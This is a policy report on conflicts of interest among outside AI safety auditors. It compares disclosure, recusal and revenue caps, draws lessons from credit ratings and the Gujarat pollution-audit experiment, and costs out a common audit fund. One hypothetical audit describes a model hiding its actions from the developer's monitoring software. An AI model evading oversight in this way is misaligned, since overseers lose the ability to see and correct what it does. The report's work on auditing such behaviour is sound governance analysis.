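Donors probably have more influence over what auditors study than over what they find. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked only for benchmarks for AI agents, and wanted them to measure abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as hacking, automating AI research or undermining human oversight. Applicants who wanted to measure something else had to explain how it could lead to such a catastrophe. A team studying whether chatbots give poor patients worse medical advice would have needed another funder. Donors' choices also affect what governments test. The British and American institutes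 used two benchmarks from an earlier Coefficient programme, LAB-Bench and Cybench, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Some people distrust this network for the opposite reason and think it exaggerates the danger. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into preventing AI catastrophes. An auditor that kept finding nothing to worry about might disappoint donors in the movement. Auditors could therefore face pressure towards alarm from their donors and towards reassurance from the companies, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

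Relying on a single donor makes this worse. Epoch publishes the size of its larger donations, and Coefficient Giving supplied about $48 million (96 percent) of the $50 million in donations with stated amounts. If Coefficient changed its priorities, Epoch would have to shrink drastically. METR names a much wider range of supporters but gives no amounts beside their names, so readers can't tell whether one of them provides most of the money. METR should publish the amounts, as Epoch does.

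Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". METR's $71 million suggests that a famous auditor can raise large sums, but that doesn't help an unknown auditor in Nairobi or Warsaw. A legal duty to have an audit every year also can't depend on whether donors choose to give.

### What the rules cover

Illinois has the only conflict rules that bind developers by law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". This test is narrower than "financial independence", as people often describe it. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The audit report must name the people involved and list their conflicts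 of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them.

| | Illinois Act | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment that depends on the result | Banned | Refused | Takes no payment from AI companies |
| Audit employee with shares in the developer | Listed in the report | Kept off the evaluation | Reduced where possible, otherwise disclosed |
| Free tokens from the developer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Accepted |
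| Gifts from the developer's employees | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Refused |

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but it is less clear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic does. The status of free tokens is also unclear. If a developer cut them off after a bad audit, the auditor could argue that part of its payment had depended on the result. Ordinary investment funds could also create problems, now that anyone can buy Anthropic shares. The US rules for financial auditors allow small indirect holdings through diversified funds, and Illinois could do the same.

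A developer that fails to get an independent audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The smallest company the law covers has $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that. The attorney general would have to decide whether to sue over a questionable auditor.

#### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath. Brundage and colleagues would make "mandatory disclosure of financial relationships" a condition of auditing. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties before they start work. This is better than a footnote in the final report because a client or regulator can still object.

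Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and may even make people feel freer to act on it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped others guess the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

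What auditors disclose also depends on what they are asked, and the AEF-1 question described earlier does not cover recent employment or job talks. METR, which contributed to AEF-1, has a broader test in its own policy. In the passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, METR's staff must write down any potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would "have materially less trust in the assessment". This test covers friendships and job talks as well as money, but METR answers the question itself, which is a weakness. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would cost little compared with its payroll and might settle some of the argument.

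#### Recusal

Keeping shareholders off an audit removes the most direct temptation. A former Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a finding lowered the share price by 5 percent, which is more than a year's pay at a salary of $400,000. Apollo's rule would exclude that person, but only from "that specific evaluation". A manager with the same shares could stay off the team and still decide its members' promotions, so recusal should cover anyone with power over the team.

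Financial recusal rules also don't cover family ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. A rule about current shares or jobs would not have covered the marriage, but some readers will trust the report less because of it. Gyges points out that accountants would generally count having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict. That standard would be hard to apply in a field as close-knit as AI auditing, but an auditor could still apply it to the lead investigator on each case.

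#### Limits on revenue from one client

To limit dependence on one client, the international ethics code for accountants requires an audit firm to take extra precautions if a listed company supplies more than 15 percent of its fees two years in a row. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to resign as the company's auditor.

A specialist AI auditor could hardly comply with the 15 percent limit. If all six companies in the White House accord hired it and paid the same amount, each would supply nearly 17 percent of its revenue. It would need a seventh client of the same size, and few other companies build frontier models. A cap of 25 or 30 percent would be more realistic for now. Large assurance firms could meet the 15 percent limit easily, but they might be protecting a much bigger consulting business with the same client. Any cap should count free tokens at list price, because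 otherwise a developer could stay under it by paying half the bill in credits.

#### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so people would also have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor. This wait would prevent them from judging their own recent work, but it would waste some of what they know. For Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in August 2026, a one-year ban on auditing would end a few months before the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

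Barring new recruits only from auditing their old employer would be cheaper. Benton could audit Google or OpenAI straight away and still advise colleagues on which of Anthropic's records to request. But a recruit might favour a former employer by being harder on its competitors, so at least one other person should check any comparison between companies.

#### No consulting for audited companies

An auditor that helped design a safety system has a reason not to find it defective. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, uses this example to show that the White House accord doesn't say what independence requires. Consulting can also bring in more money than the audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and US law now bars auditors from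 selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

The boundary is less obvious in AI, where auditors are expected to suggest improvements. In its review, METR suggested ways to improve Anthropic's survey, and Illinois requires auditors to recommend better procedures where they find serious shortcomings. If Anthropic follows the advice, METR may later have to judge a survey it helped to shape. A workable rule would let auditors say what is wrong and what a good solution must achieve, but not build the solution or charge separately for advice. Another auditor could then check whether the solution worked.

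#### Publication rights

A right to publish protects the auditor from a client that wants to hide unfavorable findings. The Illinois Act requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. But the state's attorney general and emergency agency are entitled only to the redacted report. They could better judge the redactions if they could see the unredacted report.

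Publication rules don't cover a report that an auditor never finishes. A developer that expects bad news might dismiss the auditor halfway through and hire another, and the Act doesn't require it to tell anyone. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Companies listed in the US must announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. Illinois could start with this simpler rule for AI developers, before the first audits begin in 2028.

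## Paying auditors through a common fund

If Illinois made developers announce a change of auditor, a company would find it awkward to dismiss a strict auditor, but it could still pick a lenient one at the start. A common fund would take that choice away. Developers would pay into the fund, and a separate body would assign each company an auditor and pay for the work.

Letting companies choose their auditors can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safety case is doubtful enough that each auditor has a one-in-three chance of approving it. If the developer can consult three auditors who judge independently before hiring one, the chance that at least one will approve is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. Over time, auditors also learn that leniency helps them win contracts.

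### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency would not give a bank an AAA rating, the bank would go to another that would. Investors relied on these ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

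An earlier change in who paid for bond ratings makes it easier to isolate the effect of payment. Investors originally paid, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match Moody's once issuers paid. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds on which it had more reason to be lenient, because it expected higher fees or the issuer's credit was weaker.

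*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) disputes this interpretation, finding that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. A company may tell an agency more once it has hired it, so some of the higher ratings could have been better informed. A developer might likewise be more open with an auditor it had chosen. But a company issuing an ordinary bond in the 1970s was one of a great many clients, whereas a large bank before 2008 could bring an agency a stream of mortgage deals. AI auditing has about six large clients, so it is closer to rating mortgage deals.

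The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) also defends payment by issuers. It points out that even among mortgage securities in the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is a weak defence, because an agency could rank securities correctly and still grade all of them too high.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflates them but argues that ending it would not be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency that gets work regardless of how well it performs has little reason to do the work well, and the same would be true of an AI auditor. A fund therefore has to check the quality of the work it pays for.

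The US came close to trying a similar system for credit ratings. In 2010 Congress told the SEC, the financial regulator, to study ways of assigning rating agencies to mortgage securities and similar products so that issuers could not choose the agencies themselves. In December 2012 the SEC reported on this and two alternatives, and recommended a roundtable of supporters and critics as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. The assignment system never came into force. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a business in which clients still pay for their own ratings.

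### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested something close to a common fund on pollution auditors in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, takes readings and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules already barred an audit firm from staying at one plant for more than three consecutive years, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its licence. But plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

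Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board at all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
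- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

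Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the usual system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
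| Dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants, but the remaining cluster of dust readings just under the limit shows that some continued.

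Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, and that the reforms had not simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28 percent cut in emissions. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings, and shrinks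 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 percent.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened to close plants, or had their power cut off, in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent where it was only slightly over. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reforms at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

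### What carries over to AI

The researchers made the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effect of the central pool from that of random assignment or repeat checks. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. The two-year experiment may also have been too short to reveal problems such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them. The researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would pay into such a fund.

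A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than an AI evaluation. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Even with the same version of an AI model, two competent teams can get different scores because one found a better prompt. No instrument can measure whether a safety argument is sound. If a fund paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to give the conventional answer. Pay for accuracy makes more sense for the planted cases used in proficiency tests, where the right answer is known.

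Gujarat's plants cleaned up partly because the state pollution board punished the worst offenders. A more accurate AI audit will likewise change a developer's behaviour only if a bad result has consequences.

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but needed a court's permission and did not introduce them across the state until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But the board had not introduced repeat checks at the plants as of 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). This omission is serious because a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report. Two other Indian states considered the scheme, but neither adopted any of it. India has since introduced national rules against conflicts of interest among environmental auditors, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules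 2025* argues that the country still needs pooled fees and random assignment.

### How a fund for AI audits would work

Kalkar and colleagues have drawn up a detailed plan for AI. It would work as follows:

1. A law makes developers pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected work, including how many families of models a company has, how much they change and how complex the assessment is.
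2. A fund administrator collects the money. It belongs to the body that licenses auditors but has separate governance, and neither developers nor auditors help to run it. A public body approves its budget and fees, and an outside accountant checks its books every year.
3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts, which pay for audits, a protected reserve, shared methods and new auditors, public reporting, and administration.
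4. Auditors bid by submitting a plan for the audit. A committee first judges their methods, expertise, staffing and security, and compares prices only among the bids that are good enough.
5. The committee assigns the work. If several auditors qualify, it uses rotation or a competition that does not depend on price alone. The developer can object that the chosen auditor has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick another one.
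6. The administrator pays when the auditor reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, delivering evidence that others can inspect and submitting the final assessment. The auditor must have used certified staff and followed its plan. It gets no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
7. The reserve pays for repeat tests, investigations of incidents and second opinions. Neither the developers nor the original auditor can block this work.

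Judging competence before price should prevent the undercutting seen in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues would also withhold audit findings from the administrator, so that it cannot favour auditors whose conclusions it likes. So that good work is still rewarded, the licensing body would review samples of audits and report on their quality to the committee.

All four members of the team belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would gain from a fund that paid for more evaluations. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, but recommend no particular model because there is little evidence. An insurer has reason to want an accurate audit because it pays if the audit misses a danger. But its liability is capped at the policy's limit, so it would care less about a catastrophe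 with losses far above that limit.

### Fees and trusts in other industries

Parts of this plan already exist elsewhere. The table compares four schemes that Kalkar and colleagues draw on.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Listed companies and brokers, by law | Companies choose their own auditors, whom the board inspects |
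| US drug review fees | Drug companies, by law | Nobody; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the review |
| UK skilled-person reviews | The financial firm under review | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the firm |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta's reviewers are board members with contracts from the trust |

The PCAOB is a good precedent for collecting money, because companies that don't pay its fees face legal action. But those fees pay for supervising the accounting firms, and each company still hires the firm that audits it, so the PCAOB is a poor precedent for assigning auditors.

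Drug companies have paid for the FDA to review their products since 1992, but they cannot seek a more lenient reviewer if the FDA rejects a drug. A common fund for AI audits would also charge companies fees, but it would pay private auditors to do the work, mainly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists. Companies that pay the fees can still have some influence without choosing the reviewer. For example, Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its performance goals with the industry, including how fast it should finish reviews.

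In a skilled-person review, the FCA orders an independent expert to examine a financial firm, and the firm pays even if the FCA appointed the expert. This arrangement would suit the reserve in an AI fund, since a regulator could order a second opinion after an accident and charge the developer for it. The regulator should always appoint the expert, because a firm that can appoint its own still has some freedom to choose a lenient one.

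Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the board for six years and cannot take the money back. Trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early. A developer could set up a similar trust for auditors without waiting for a law. However, the money runs out, and the board relies on Meta to top it up. Near the end of the six years, its members would have the same reason to please Meta as any auditor hoping for a new contract.

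### Following one audit through the fund

Suppose a law creates a fund for six developers, and one of them is due for its yearly audit. The administrator publishes a request for bids, and three auditors reply. One offers three specialists for four weeks at a very low price, but plans only a single attempt at each task and no work on prompts or tools. The committee rejects it without considering the price. The other two bids are both good enough, and neither auditor has worked for this developer before, so the committee picks the cheaper one. The developer objects because one of the chosen auditor's specialists left the developer's staff six months ago. The auditor replaces that person and the work goes ahead.

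The winning bid includes the same team and tests as the earlier examples in this report, plus two people to interview staff and read records.

| Item | How the fund prices it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five technical specialists for eight weeks | $10,000 each per week | $400,000 |
| Two interviewers for four weeks | $5,000 each per week | $40,000 |
| 4.2 billion tokens from the developer's model | $10 per million | $42,000 |
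| 25 chips for a week of white-box work | $3 an hour each | $12,600 |
| Test computers and grading by another company's model | Market price | $6,300 |
| Extra computing for unexpected results | Half as much again | $30,450 |
| Total | | $531,350 |

The fund should publish standard weekly rates for each kind of specialist, so that auditors don't win contracts by underpaying their staff. It would have to raise these rates at least once a year to keep up with market pay. If it based them on government salaries, METR could not afford to bid.

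Computing is harder to price because the company under audit sells the main item. An unreleased model has no list price, and a developer could use up an auditor's budget by setting a high one. If the fund paid list price, the developer would get part of its fee back. It would be better for the law to make developers supply a stated number of tokens free, at a stated speed and by a stated date. The $10 price in the table would then be used only to value the contribution. The fund, rather than the auditor, should hold the credits so that the developer cannot punish an auditor by withdrawing them.

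The administrator pays the $440,000 for staff in four equal parts, one at the start of the audit and one at each of the three milestones. We added the payment at the start because a small auditor might otherwise have to find $250,000 for five weeks of specialists' pay before it finished collecting data.

In the sixth week, the auditor finds that the model sometimes hides what it is doing from the developer's monitoring software. The auditor uses the extra computing to investigate, without asking the developer for more. The developer disputes the finding, so the reserve pays a second auditor to repeat the main run. This takes $18,000 worth of tokens and $40,000 for two specialists for two weeks, or $58,000 in all. Because the first auditor followed its plan, it receives its last payment whether or not the second one agrees. If the second auditor found careless work, the first would be less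 likely to win the next assignment.

Gujarat's practice of repeating a fifth of audits would not work here. With six audits a year, the fund would repeat only about one, which is too few to show which auditors are reliable. The fund should instead repeat part of every audit.

### Cost and delay

Six audits like this would cost about $3.2 million a year, and a $58,000 repeat test for each would add $348,000. This estimate also assumes $2 million for shared tests and training, and $2.6 million for ten administrators, each paid $200,000 plus 30 percent overhead. The total is about $8.1 million, or $1.4 million per developer. That is less than 0.3 percent of revenue for a company that only just falls under the Illinois law. But administration takes up nearly a third of the budget, which is a lot for a fund with six clients. A body that already supervises auditors could run the fund more cheaply.

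Permanent teams inside all six companies would cost far more, about $19 million a year for staff. The companies could easily afford this, since Meta's trust alone provided nearly $22 million a year on average.

Delay is a more serious problem. If bids, selection and objections took six weeks, an eight-week audit would end 14 weeks after the request. By then the developer could have released a successor to the audited model. A developer might also blame the fund for holding up a release and press for shorter audits.

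The committee could avoid most of this delay by assigning an auditor to a company for two or three years under a contract that covers each new model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which is true of AI. A three-year limit, like Gujarat's, would stop the auditor from becoming too close to the company. To investigate accidents, the fund needs auditors who have already passed security checks and can start the same day. A round of bidding would have delayed METR's investigation at OpenAI by weeks.

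### Too few auditors to rotate

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers could use. AI has far fewer audit firms. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier models, and many of them work for governments.

Still, the six audits in the example need 240 weeks of specialists' time, about as much as five people work in a year. The shortage would be worst if all six were due on the same date, because the fund would then need 30 specialists at once. The administrator could prevent this by spreading the audits over the year.

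It would be harder to find enough separate organisations. With three qualified auditors, each could examine two developers and swap developers every three years, and none would gain customers by being lenient. But the fund could hardly dismiss a bad auditor if the other two were fully booked. It might also start with fewer than three, since METR refuses AI companies' money and would have to decide whether that includes a compulsory fee paid through a fund. The account for new auditors is therefore essential. Large assurance firms could add capacity sooner, but the committee would have to exclude any that do a lot of consulting for the developer being audited.

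### Capture of the administrator

Capture means that an organisation starts to serve the interests of the people it is supposed to control. A common fund moves the choice of auditor from each developer to one committee, which gives every developer a reason to influence that committee. Developers could lobby over who sits on it, argue that only their preferred methods count as competent, or press for a low budget. Auditors could also capture the committee. If its experts all had close ties to METR, they might reject a bid from a team that worried about different risks.

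Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms and public rules for the committee, whose members would disclose conflicts of interest and recuse themselves when they have one. Companies and auditors could give technical advice but not vote. These precautions are sensible, but the committee will need people who understand frontier models, and most such people have worked for a developer or an auditor. It could include some experts from other fields, such as statisticians and safety engineers, who can recognise a weak test without having trained a model.

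Keeping secret which tests the fund will repeat is just as important. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Its staff had revised their work before the inspectors arrived. An AI auditor that knew which tests would be repeated could do those carefully and rush the rest.

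### The missing legal duty to pay

No law yet requires developers to pay into such a fund. Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, and the White House accord is voluntary. The companies could start a fund themselves by each putting five years of fees, about $6.8 million on the figures above, into an irrevocable trust. This would protect auditors from a sudden loss of income. But it would not oblige developers to give auditors access, and a developer that expected a damaging report could easily afford to abandon the money.

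A compulsory fund would also need penalties large enough to deter companies from skipping audits. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first failure to get an audit is $1 million, which is less than the yearly fee in the example. Gujarat can close a plant that submits no audit and cut off its water and electricity, but around three in ten plants in the experiment still submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or said the rules did not apply to them, while others risked the penalties.
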